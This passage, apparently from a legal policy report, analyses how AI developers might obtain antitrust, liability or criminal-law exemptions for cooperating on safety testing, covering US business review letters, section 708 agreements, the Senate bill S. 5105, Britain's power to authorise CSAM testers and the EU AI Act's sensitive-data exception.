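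An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from CBRN weapons. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). He objected that companies would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

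The bill's thresholds support that criticism. A developer could have been liable for negligently causing $900 million of damage but not $1.1 billion, so it would have lost its legal reason to take care just as the harm became catastrophic. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, adds that the law typically imposes liability for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault. In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability protection and had been silent on it. Miller (2026) reports in *It's just a bill* that both companies then endorsed a different bill that requires outside audits.

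Supporters of a conditional shield can point to the last row of the table, where the company tests because it would be immune. Victims there would bear $5 million of expected losses, slightly less than the $6 million they would bear if the company skipped the test and stayed liable. But if it tested and stayed liable, they would bear only $2 million. Immunity also removes the legal reason to fix what the test finds, and the example assumes that the company makes the repairs. A shield that required companies to test, but not to act on the results, could therefore improve safety very little.

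Liability also has limits as a deterrent to catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than its assets are worth, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds that amount. Insurance can help if insurers check a company's precautions before setting its premium. Brundage and many co-authors, including Weil, want governments to clarify whether insurance policies cover AI risks and to require explicit coverage from the frontier developers they buy from.

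Legislators could also keep a developer's safety report out of evidence while still allowing people to sue the developer. Congress did this for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which makes certain safety analyses privileged but leaves patients' original medical records available as evidence. A similar rule for AI tests would remove much of the reason developers have to avoid writing frank reports. It would also deprive some injured people of their best evidence, so the privilege would be easier to justify if it applied only to developers that repaired the fault or withdrew the model.

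## Getting permission or an exemption under existing law

A privilege for safety reports would need a new statute, but a developer that wants an answer before its next release has to use existing procedures. Export law has licences and exceptions, and most of the other useful procedures concern competition law. Two plans by the invented company and its two rivals will serve as test cases. In the first, an exchange of warnings, the three companies describe to one another a fault that their models share. In the second, a joint delay, they also promise not to release the affected models until all three companies have repaired theirs.

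### Letters from the antitrust agencies

A company that is unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* requires applicants to describe a plan they have not yet carried out, hand over every operative document and disclose any oral understandings. The department may refuse to answer. The letter covers only the companies that requested it, so if several developers obtained one for a plan to exchange warnings, it would not protect a developer that joined later.

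The department stopped issuing these letters in 2021 and restarted the programme on 8 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), the department used to answer within three to six months, and staff shortages may make it slower now. Even if the invented company applied on the day its board approved the release, the answer would probably take at least three months (about 13 weeks) and arrive after the planned launch in week 12.

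Disclosure may deter companies more than the wait does. The department publishes the request and its reply as soon as it answers, and the supporting documents within 30 days. A company can ask it to withhold particular documents for a stated period if publishing them would cause harm, and a description of an unrepaired fault ought to qualify. Even if a company withdraws its request, the department may keep the documents and use them for any governmental purpose, so companies that described a joint delay might be supplying evidence for a case against themselves.

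A favourable letter states only what the department intends on that date. According to the procedure, the department has never brought a criminal case after saying it did not intend to act, as long as the companies had disclosed everything. That should reassure executives who fear prison. But a letter does not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, such as the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic*, from suing.

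The department can also withdraw a letter. On 5 August 2026, four weeks after the restart, it revoked its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued To Institutional Shareholder Services* explains that the department objected to the firm's move into corporate consulting, which it said conflicted with the firm's original description of its business. The letter had lasted 39 years, so its revocation is little evidence that the department withdraws letters lightly. But AI developers change their products much faster, and a letter about one generation of models may not describe what the companies are doing a year later.

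The Federal Trade Commission similarly issues advisory opinions. The commissioners can answer new or important questions themselves, and FTC staff can answer others. If the commissioners change their minds, they will not act against a company for what it did in good faith under the earlier opinion, as long as it had disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told. Staff opinions don't include this promise. The FTC also normally declines requests that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing, which is a problem for companies whose case depends on how dangerous an unreleased model is. Its opinions are also public, and they don't prevent private or state lawsuits.

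### The 2020 pandemic procedure

The agencies have answered much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* set a target of seven calendar days for answering requests about public health and safety. The agencies said only that they would "aim" to meet it, and the seven days began once they had all the information they needed. Arnold & Porter (2020) warned clients that an answer within seven days of first contact was unlikely.

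Applicants to the Justice Department had to explain how their plan related to COVID-19, name the participants and major expected customers, and state which products and places it covered and how long it would last. They also had to attach any contracts and provide what they knew about competing suppliers. The resulting letter was good for one year, and the companies could ask for another. The department already had a similar expedited procedure for hurricanes.

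On 30 March 2020, five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, asked the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan to work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department to find, import and distribute masks, gowns, gloves and medicines. Five days later, the head of its antitrust division replied that the Justice Department did not intend to challenge them (Delrahim, 2020). The Justice Department does not normally review conduct that has already begun, as some of this work had, but it made an exception because the President had declared a national emergency.

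Delrahim gave two main reasons. First, courts treat private companies as immune from antitrust law when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their cooperation and an agency supervises it, and FEMA would direct most of the distributors' work. Second, the rule of reason would apply to the rest of the work, and the plan looked beneficial because it would bring scarce goods to market faster.

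The distributors accepted conditions for any work they did without officials present:

- they would not use the collaboration to raise prices or to reduce output or quality;
- they would make all reasonable efforts to give commercially sensitive information only to the agency that asked for it, and not to one another;
- they would end the collaboration when the shortages ended, and notify the department;
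- they would work with the department to seal off sensitive material produced along the way.

The speed was partly due to unusual circumstances. Antitrust lawyers from the department were already attending meetings about the supply effort, so they could check the companies' account against what they had seen. But another distributor, AmerisourceBergen, soon got its own letter within what Delrahim called an "ambitious seven-day target", according to Law360's *DOJ Won't Challenge Medicine Distributor During Crisis*. Morrison Foerster counts nine letters in 2020, after a decade in which companies made fewer than five requests a year.

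### An AI request on the same pattern

The exchange of warnings could follow this pattern closely. The three companies could ask for permission to send technical descriptions of one named fault to CAISI, the government's testing centre, for six months. CAISI would remove anything about customers or release dates before passing the descriptions on. Each company would decide alone how to repair its model and when to sell it. A department lawyer could attend any meeting, and the arrangement would end once the companies had fixed the fault.

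Such a request would be at least as narrow as the distributors'. It would lack the support of a declared emergency and an agency with FEMA's powers, since CAISI tests models by agreement and does not direct private companies. Those gaps weaken the immunity argument, but the companies would hardly need it, because exchanging warnings does not restrict anyone's output. Delay is the greater obstacle, because the 2020 procedure covered only the pandemic and the department has announced no fast procedure for AI.

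The joint delay does not fit the pattern, however carefully the companies draft it, because the distributors promised not to reduce output and a delay is meant to reduce it temporarily. The companies would have to rely on immunity instead. *Byers v. Intuit* (2010), which Delrahim cites, helps them more than the distributors' letter does. In that case, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of antitrust claims against tax-software companies whose agreement with the Internal Revenue Service limited how many taxpayers could file for free.

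By analogy, if the Commerce Department signed an agreement requiring the three companies to hold back the affected models, and supervised the delay, the companies could claim immunity even against private plaintiffs. The government would have to take responsibility for the decision. If officials merely knew of the delay and approved of it, the companies would have no more protection than the oil companies had in *Socony-Vacuum*. The June 2026 executive order does not help, because it leaves participation in the early-access framework voluntary. The companies would also have to establish their immunity in court after someone sued them.

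### Notification under the research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, offers less protection than immunity but requires no approval. Companies that sign a written agreement for a joint research venture have 90 days to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who is taking part and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a short notice. The companies need not describe a fault in their models, so notification reveals much less than a business review.

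The act requires courts to judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, even if the companies never notify anyone. If they do notify, plaintiffs who win can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount, under federal law and similar state laws. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $5, the companies would owe $50 million instead of $150 million, before interest and legal costs. They would still have to defend the lawsuit, and a court could still order them to stop. As Felstead notes, the act also lets a successful defendant recover its legal fees in some cases, which may discourage the weakest claims.

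Joint red-teaming and shared test methods probably qualify, because the act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Exchanging warnings could also qualify if the companies did so under a written agreement to investigate the fault. An informal call between two safety teams might not qualify, because the relevant protection applies to people making or performing a contract.

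The act does not protect agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. It therefore probably does not protect a joint delay. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection as only partial for this reason among others. A qualifying standards body can cap its own damages by notifying the agencies, but the act's definition of such a body excludes the companies that take part in it. Three developers that wrote a safety threshold through a standards body could therefore still face triple damages.

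### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the strongest protection of any existing route, and it is the only one here that might cover a joint delay. It allows the President, or an official acting for the President, to bring competitors together to make "voluntary agreements" that support national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

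Companies can suggest such an agreement but cannot start one by filing a form. An official must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes, and must consult the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman. The meetings must be announced publicly in advance, chaired by an official and fully transcribed, although the government can close them to protect secrets. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve its purpose.

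A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. It has to prove that its conduct fell within the agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The defence fails if the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

These steps take time even in an emergency. In the pandemic, the President delegated the power on 27 March 2020, and FEMA's agreement on medical supplies took effect on 17 August. The five distributors used the weaker but faster procedure and received their letter in early April.

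Section 708 does not exclude agreements to limit output, so in principle three developers could agree to hold back models that can attack power grids until grid operators repair their software. That purpose clearly counts as protecting critical infrastructure. A general agreement to slow AI research would be much harder to justify, because the Attorney General would have to find that nothing less restrictive would work. Officials who are already sceptical of an antitrust exemption may not want to make that finding.

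Many of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 is exempt. Holland & Knight (2025) report that Congress moved one such deadline from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026. Companies should still check which official now holds the section 708 power, because a later executive order adjusted some of the President's delegations under the act (Inside Government Contracts).

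### General guidance and the 2014 statement

Companies do not need permission for a practice if the agencies have already explained that they do not object to it. The model is the policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and FTC issued on 10 April 2014. It grew out of a single business review in 2000, in which the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to let energy companies exchange information about cyber threats. In the 2014 statement, the agencies extended the same reasoning to everyone.

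The agencies left the statement in place when they withdrew their wider guidelines in December 2024. But Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues that it no longer covers enough, because AI developers also need to share jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways of defeating a model's safeguards. These are more sensitive than the technical threat data the statement covers. A working jailbreak, for example, reveals a weakness in a rival's product that the rival has a commercial reason to keep quiet. New guidance would have to state whether the agencies regard such information as commercially sensitive.

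Guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, although courts may find it persuasive, according to Mondaq. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection, but only for cybersecurity. Under the act, companies that exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes do not violate antitrust law, so private plaintiffs have no antitrust claim against them for the exchange. A jailbreak that lets a criminal break into computers might count as such an indicator, but one that produces instructions for a biological weapon is hard to describe as a cybersecurity threat. The act first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, so companies need to check that it is in force before relying on it.

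Britain has tried more active guidance for environmental agreements, which raise a similar problem. El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) credits the British academic Grant Murray with comparing climate and AI safety, where a company that moves first bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Under guidance from 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority invites companies to discuss draft environmental agreements informally. It does not fine companies that did so if it raised no concerns or they addressed the ones it raised. An AI version could give quicker answers than an American business review, but it would not stop private claims either. The article also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies endorse impressive principles without showing that they meet them.

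### The 2026 inquiry

The American agencies have been considering new guidance since 23 February 2026, when they opened a public inquiry on collaborations between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked them to update the 2014 statement and create safe harbours for work on both AI security and AI safety. It endorsed a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to list the conduct that would disqualify a collaboration from a safe harbour. The list includes plain agreements on price or output, exchanges of sensitive information unnecessary for the work, and rules that exclude others without a technical or investment reason.

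The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes restoring the old safe harbour, with its 20 per cent market share limit, and raising the limit to 25 per cent for research. This might help smaller developers. Its suggestions on cyber threat data and open safety standards would do more for the market leaders, because neither depends on market share.

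The withdrawn guidelines also protected research ventures if at least three comparable independent research efforts existed outside the venture. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked together, whether they qualified would depend on whether the agencies counted companies such as SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese developers as comparable. Felstead doubts that either test would help the leading laboratories much.

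ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* discusses AI mainly as software that helps competitors set prices, and does not mention cooperation on safety. If guidelines addressed only pricing software, they could mention AI throughout and a lawyer advising a red team would still not know whether the team could work with competitors on safety.

In July, the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance specific to AI safety. In November, one expert surveyed by the Chamber thought a business review letter was well suited to the issue but lacked confidence in today's agencies. By early December, neither new guidelines nor a business review letter on AI safety had appeared publicly.

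A company may have applied even though no letter has appeared, because the department publishes a request only when it answers, and a company that applied when the programme reopened in July would have waited only five months. But since July, at least, developers could have applied without waiting for new guidelines. Until one applies with a specific plan, officials can reasonably say that they have had nothing to approve.

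### Sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox allows supervised tests under relaxed rules, but its operator can relax only the rules that the legislature allows it to. Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, a developer tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act.

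This protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the test and gave guidance on how to comply. A competition authority would therefore have to join the sandbox before three rivals could rely on the protection. The developer remains liable for damage to others. Another article of the act relaxes a general law directly, by allowing some reuse of personal data in a sandbox for projects in the public interest, under strict conditions. Neither provision permits a tester to generate CSAM.

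American sandboxes offer even less relief from the laws that obstruct safety work. A Texas statute in force since January 2026 lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months with some state requirements waived, but a state cannot waive federal export, antitrust or criminal law. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to let companies seek two-year waivers of federal agencies' rules through the White House science office. Congress would have to pass the bill, and because it focuses on agency rules, it suits export regulations better than the Sherman Act, which is a statute.

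Federal agencies can waive some of their own regulations, but they can excuse a company from a statute only if Congress gave them that power. The Supreme Court rejected a general presidential power to waive statutes in *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Copyright law expressly allows exemptions, so researchers could ask the Librarian of Congress for one in 2024. The federal laws on child abuse images contain no similar provision.

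### Choosing a route

The table compares the routes as they apply to cooperation between rival developers.

| Route | Who starts it | What companies disclose | Time | Whom it binds | Private and state lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The companies | The full plan and documents, normally made public | Usually 3–6 months; a 7-day target in 2020 | Nobody | Can proceed |
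| FTC advisory opinion | The companies | The full plan, normally made public | Usually several months | The FTC, in part, if the commissioners issue it | Can proceed |
| Research act notification | The companies | Participants and aims, made public | File within 90 days of signing; no approval needed | Courts, for covered research | Can proceed, but under the rule of reason and for actual losses only |
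| Section 708 agreement | The government | Discussions in recorded meetings, partly public | Nearly 5 months in 2020 | Courts, if the company proves it complied | Company has a defence |
| Agency guidance | The agencies | Nothing | No deadline | Nobody | Can proceed, though courts may find it persuasive |
| EU AI Act sandbox | The developer | Test plan and results, to the authority | Depends on the authority | Participating authorities, on fines | Claims for damage can proceed |

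For its 12-week release, the invented company should put the exchange of warnings into a written research agreement, notify the agencies under the research act, and avoid discussing release dates. It can apply for a business review letter at the same time, but only for a later, wider exchange, because the department reviews only proposed conduct. Each company should decide alone whether to delay. If all three believe that only a common delay would be safe, they should ask the government to sponsor an agreement under section 708, and expect the agreement to take longer than the repair.

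## Changing the law

When no existing permission covers a safety measure, its supporters need a new rule, and much depends on the wording. A statute that simply exempted "good-faith safety testing" would leave a court to guess whether the exemption covers storing the results, whether a hobbyist can claim it, and who has to prove good faith. Anyone drafting an exemption has to answer at least six questions:

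- What conduct does the law protect?
- Who qualifies?
- What conditions must they meet?
- Who bears the burden of proof?
- Who supervises them?
- When does the protection end?

### Britain's power to authorise testers

On 12 November 2025, British ministers proposed letting approved organisations test whether AI models can produce CSAM. The UK government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), states flatly that criminal liability prevents developers from testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written for the House of Lords, more accurately describes companies as legally blocked or facing "significant legal risk". British law already has a defence for people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a developer could argue that a safety test does this. But the developer would have to win that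 argument at a criminal trial, so few lawyers would advise relying on it.

The press release also cites Internet Watch Foundation figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report concerns a webpage, which may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them showed the most severe abuse. The figures do not show how much of this material better testing would have prevented.

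The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April, and its two sections on testing took effect on 29 June. They do not yet protect developers who generate illegal images in tests. Section 111 only lets the Secretary of State create a defence through regulations, and under section 252 both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. As of early December, more than a year after announcing the plan, ministers do not appear to have made any regulations.

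The power is broad. It covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone built or adapted it to do so. "In connection with" should cover storing an image to compare it with the output of a repaired model. It less clearly covers using the images to train a filter, because that is repair rather than testing. The regulations could settle whether such training is covered.

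Section 112 lists the offences the defence can apply to. They include making, showing and possessing indecent images of children, so a tester could show an image to the engineer fixing the fault. The American defence for people who possess fewer than three images does not allow this. The list also covers extreme pornography, some intimate images of adults, and written guidance on abusing children. An earlier clause in the bill covered only tools for generating abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government wanted to allow tests for other harms too, including advice on grooming. The scheme can therefore cover chatbots as well as image generators.

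Section 112's list leaves out two offences that the same act creates and that were not yet in force in August. They concern realistic pornographic images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity that appears to involve a child under 16. A test for extreme pornography could produce either kind of image. The gap may do little harm, because both offences have their own defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess or publish the image. Ministers can also add offences to the list by regulation, again with the approval of both Houses.

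Only people authorised by the Secretary of State will qualify. Ministers named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates, and officials could also be authorised, according to the memorandum. The regulations may set conditions, impose fees to cover the scheme's costs, and let the Secretary of State vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government promised to consult experts on keeping the images secure and supporting the staff who see them.

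Ministers may also make breaching a condition an offence punishable only by a fine. The act does not settle whether a tester who does so also loses the defence. A fine may be enough for an engineer who forgets to log a file, but someone who takes images home should face prosecution for the ordinary offence. The regulations need to separate these cases, because a careful lawyer would still hesitate to approve a test if even a minor breach removed the defence.

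The act also leaves the burden of proof to the regulations. The accused must prove several of the act's other defences. An authorised tester would find it fairly easy to prove this one, since the authorisation itself would be most of the evidence. Parliament set no expiry date.

The Home Office argued that so much should be left to regulations because testers and technology change quickly, and a gap in authorisation could itself put children at risk. This is a reasonable argument for flexible conditions but a weaker excuse for the delay in writing the first set, because testers cannot use the principle Parliament approved until those conditions exist.

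Authorisation also permits testing but does not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Parliament could hardly require companies to run a test that was still a crime, so authorisation had to come first.

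### What an American testing defence would need

The American proposals are less complete. Lehane asks for immunity, and Pfefferkorn would limit it to a company's own staff and contractors. The proposals cover which conduct is protected, who qualifies and some conditions, but not who would inspect the testers or when the protection would end.

A promise from the Justice Department would not bind state prosecutors or a later administration, so a lasting defence has to come from Congress. Congress could copy the British structure by having a federal agency authorise named testers and by listing the offences covered, but it would have to deal with several American complications.

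The list of protected acts would need to include producing, receiving and attempting to produce an image, under both section 2252A and section 1466A. Protecting possession alone would leave the test itself illegal. Only some states exempt adversarial testing, so Congress would also have to override state laws or leave testers to check them one by one. The duty to report to the CyberTipline needs its own rule. An authorised laboratory could send one report per test, with a count and a description, so that police do not receive thousands of reports about images with no suspect.

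The hardest choice is whether survivors, who can currently sue under section 2252A, should keep that right against authorised testers. A statute could protect these testers from prosecution but let a survivor claim compensation if a test reproduced their face and the image leaked. That would give the company a strong reason to keep the images secure. Some legal risk would remain, but damages for a leak are unlikely to deter an engineer as much as a prison sentence for running the test.

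Until Congress acts, even a working British scheme would only partly help American developers. An authorised team in London could generate the images and measure how often a model fails. But if the team sent an image to an engineer in San Francisco, the engineer could commit a federal crime by receiving it. So the company would have to fix the model in Britain or describe the failure to its American engineers without the image.

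### S. 5105 and joint delays

British ministers chose to approve testers in advance, whereas a bill in Congress would let rival developers cooperate first and justify it later in court. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), S. 5105, would exempt some cooperation on AI risks from antitrust law. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, the sponsors mainly argue that developers are the first to see distillation attacks but legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together.

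The bill covers six risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help with a CBRN weapon or an offensive cyber weapon;
- disruption or loss of control of critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
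- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms;
- weak protection against unauthorised access, where this creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

This list is long but leaves out much of what developers have been sued over. The bill would not help companies that want to compare how their chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers, or their safeguards against CSAM. Existing law probably allows both conversations if the companies keep to technical matters, but their lawyers would still be uncertain.

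The bill treats exchanging information differently from holding back a model. Suppose the invented company's models and those of its two rivals have the same fault, which lets criminals use them to attack power grids. The companies could exchange technical descriptions of the fault, and lend each other staff or software to repair it, without telling the government. They would have to use what they received for security, and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

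If the companies also wanted to delay their models together, they would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the delay the same day. This is much faster than getting a business review letter or a section 708 agreement. But the bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require the companies to report when the danger has passed. A rule that a delay lapses after 90 days unless the companies give fresh notice would correct this without slowing them at the start.

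The bill provides an affirmative defence for both kinds of cooperation. A company that is sued must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to allow other purposes if they are an insubstantial part of the action, which is sensible because almost any delay also affects sales. But an honest company could still lose the defence if one executive wrote an email welcoming the chance to catch up with a competitor.

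The burden of proof also limits how far the bill would reduce the chilling effect. Judges usually cannot decide what a company's purpose was until both sides have exchanged documents, so subscribers like those in *Buist v. Anthropic* could still put the companies through an expensive lawsuit, even if the companies eventually won. If the defence failed, the ordinary penalties would apply, including triple damages. A lawyer could approve an exchange of warnings with much more confidence than today, but would still want a careful written record before approving a joint delay.

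The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. If the companies had proved their defence, the Attorney General would have to show that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough. A long delay by American developers might increase those risks, for example, by letting a Chinese competitor release a less protected model first. The bill would therefore let safety outweigh competition for a limited set of dangers, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *Professional Engineers*.

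The exemption covers federal antitrust laws and state antitrust laws consistent with them, but it does not protect a company from Article 101 in Europe. It also does not override privacy law, contracts or trade secrets, so a developer that warned its rivals about a suspicious customer would still need to check whether it could lawfully share that customer's data.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the companion bill H.R. 9914, has nine sponsors from both parties. It was also referred on 23 July, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action by late August. Like the Remote Access Security Act, both bills will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress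 has not acted.

### The 2015 act as a precedent

The sponsors borrowed much of their wording from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The antitrust agencies had issued their statement on cyber threats 20 months before Congress passed that act, but the statement could not stop private or state lawsuits. The act protects companies that exchange threat information or help each other deal with a threat.

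S. 5105 is stricter than this precedent in some respects and looser in others. Unlike S. 5105, the 2015 act does not expressly require companies to prove good faith or an exclusive purpose before they can use its antitrust protection. But it does not cover joint delays, which are the riskiest part of the new bill. The 2015 act also states that it does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. S. 5105 repeats most of that list for exchanges of information but omits customer lists and competitive plans. The sponsors may have had good reasons, since developers need to identify suspicious accounts to stop distillation and discuss release dates to plan a delay. But the omission removes two warnings that would have helped a court recognise a cartel.

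It is hard to tell whether the 2015 act increased sharing. Just Security's article in support of the new bill argues that the act greatly improved legal certainty, though it may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed. That is plausible, but it is a lawyer's assessment, not a measurement. The best-known figures come from a 2024 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which found that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by about 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. But that system passes information through the government, while the antitrust clause protects companies that deal with each other directly, and nobody keeps a public count of those direct exchanges.

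The expiry date has caused more obvious trouble. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, in the law that ended the government shutdown, but only until the end of January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, and exchanges after that date will be protected only if it is extended again. The act still protects exchanges that took place while it was in force, so companies do not become liable for past warnings when it lapses.

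S. 5105 has no expiry date. This avoids the problem, but it would leave definitions written in 2026 in force until Congress found time to change them. A better compromise would be a law that expires after perhaps five years, continues to protect conduct from before its expiry, and requires a public count of exchanges and delays well before that date. The count would give Congress evidence for deciding whether to renew the law. Congress largely lacked such evidence in 2025.

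### The EU's exception for sensitive data

The EU has written a narrower exception, for a test that needs private information. To check whether an AI system for screening job applications rejects more people from one ethnic group, an employer has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity. But the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data about ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters. A company can ask for explicit consent, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would distort the result.

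Article 10(5) of the AI Act, passed in 2024, permits this processing when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring. The provider must meet several conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities;
- only authorised staff have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access;
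- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the company also needs one of the six ordinary lawful bases. It can start without a regulator's permission, but data-protection authorities can investigate afterwards, and the company has to show them that it met the conditions.

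The Digital Omnibus, the amendment in force since July 2026, moved the exception into a new Article 4a and extended it beyond providers of high-risk systems to companies that use such systems and to other AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", but the legislators restored the stricter test after the EU's data-protection authorities objected. The amendment let more companies use the exception without lowering the standard for using it, which is a useful pattern for amending an exemption.

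The exception solves only the legal part of the problem. Applicants still don't have to reveal their ethnicity, so a company that has never collected the data may have none to test with. The duty to delete the data can also make later checks harder. If the employer installs a new version of the system a year later, it may have to collect the data again to find out whether the bias has returned.

### Large firms and false pretexts

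The main objection to all these exemptions is that powerful companies will benefit most, or will use safety as an excuse for something else. Each text contains safeguards against this, but the safeguards have different weak points.

The British scheme protects well against impostors, because an offender cannot claim to be a tester without an authorisation. A dishonest employee of an authorised company is a greater danger, so the conditions on access and storage matter more than the application form. The act does not require ministers to publish the conditions they set or the names of authorised testers, and Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to judge whether the Home Office is careful.

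Fees could favour large companies, because if supervising each tester costs the same, a small developer would pay a much larger share of its revenue than Google. The act lets regulations make different provision for different purposes, so ministers could charge small companies and charities less. They could also authorise a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models for developers that cannot afford a secure laboratory.

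The European exception needs no authorisation, which helps small companies, but its ban on access by other parties may hurt them. A large company can examine sensitive data with its own specialists, while a small one would often prefer to hire an outside auditor and has to work out whether the auditor counts as another party. Because nobody checks in advance, a company could also more easily keep the data for years on the pretext that it was still correcting bias, particularly if it had chosen a long retention period. The written records make this easier to prove, but only if an authority investigates.

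The objection is most serious for S. 5105, because it would let leading developers agree not to compete for a time. A Just Security article, written by members of an institute that contributed to the bill, concludes that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That confidence seems too high. The burden of proof, the internal controls and the power to seek an injunction would all deter an obvious cartel, but they would work less well against companies that face a real danger and choose the response that suits them best.

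One weak point of the bill is that the Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to seek injunctions. Secrecy makes sense for the technical details of an unrepaired fault, but it would also keep customers from learning that a delay existed. The bill preserves private lawsuits over conduct it does not exempt, yet a plaintiff would struggle to plead an agreement that nobody had disclosed. Supervision would therefore depend mostly on one office, whose leadership changed several times in 2026. Congress could require the department to publish each notice, without the dangerous details, once the companies had repaired the fault or after a fixed period.

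The bill is also weak on boycotts. Its list of forbidden conduct applies to exchanges of information but not to agreements that limit the release or use of AI. Developers that jointly refused to serve suspected distillers could call this a limit on use and give notice. The sponsors may want that when the customer works for a hostile government. But the same wording might cover a joint decision to cut off a start-up that builds a rival product on the developers' models, if the developers could point to a plausible security risk. The exclusive-purpose test should defeat a false claim, but the start-up might go out of business before a court ruled. Congress could extend the ban on boycotts to agreements that limit release or use, with a narrow exception for customers linked to the four named countries.

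Smaller developers could also use the bill, since it applies to any two companies, not only members of the Frontier Model Forum. But it does not require leading developers to include them. A start-up that never hears about a shared fault will fix its model later than its rivals, which harms both safety and competition. Requiring companies to send urgent warnings to every developer likely to have the same fault would address both concerns, but it would also make a leak more likely.

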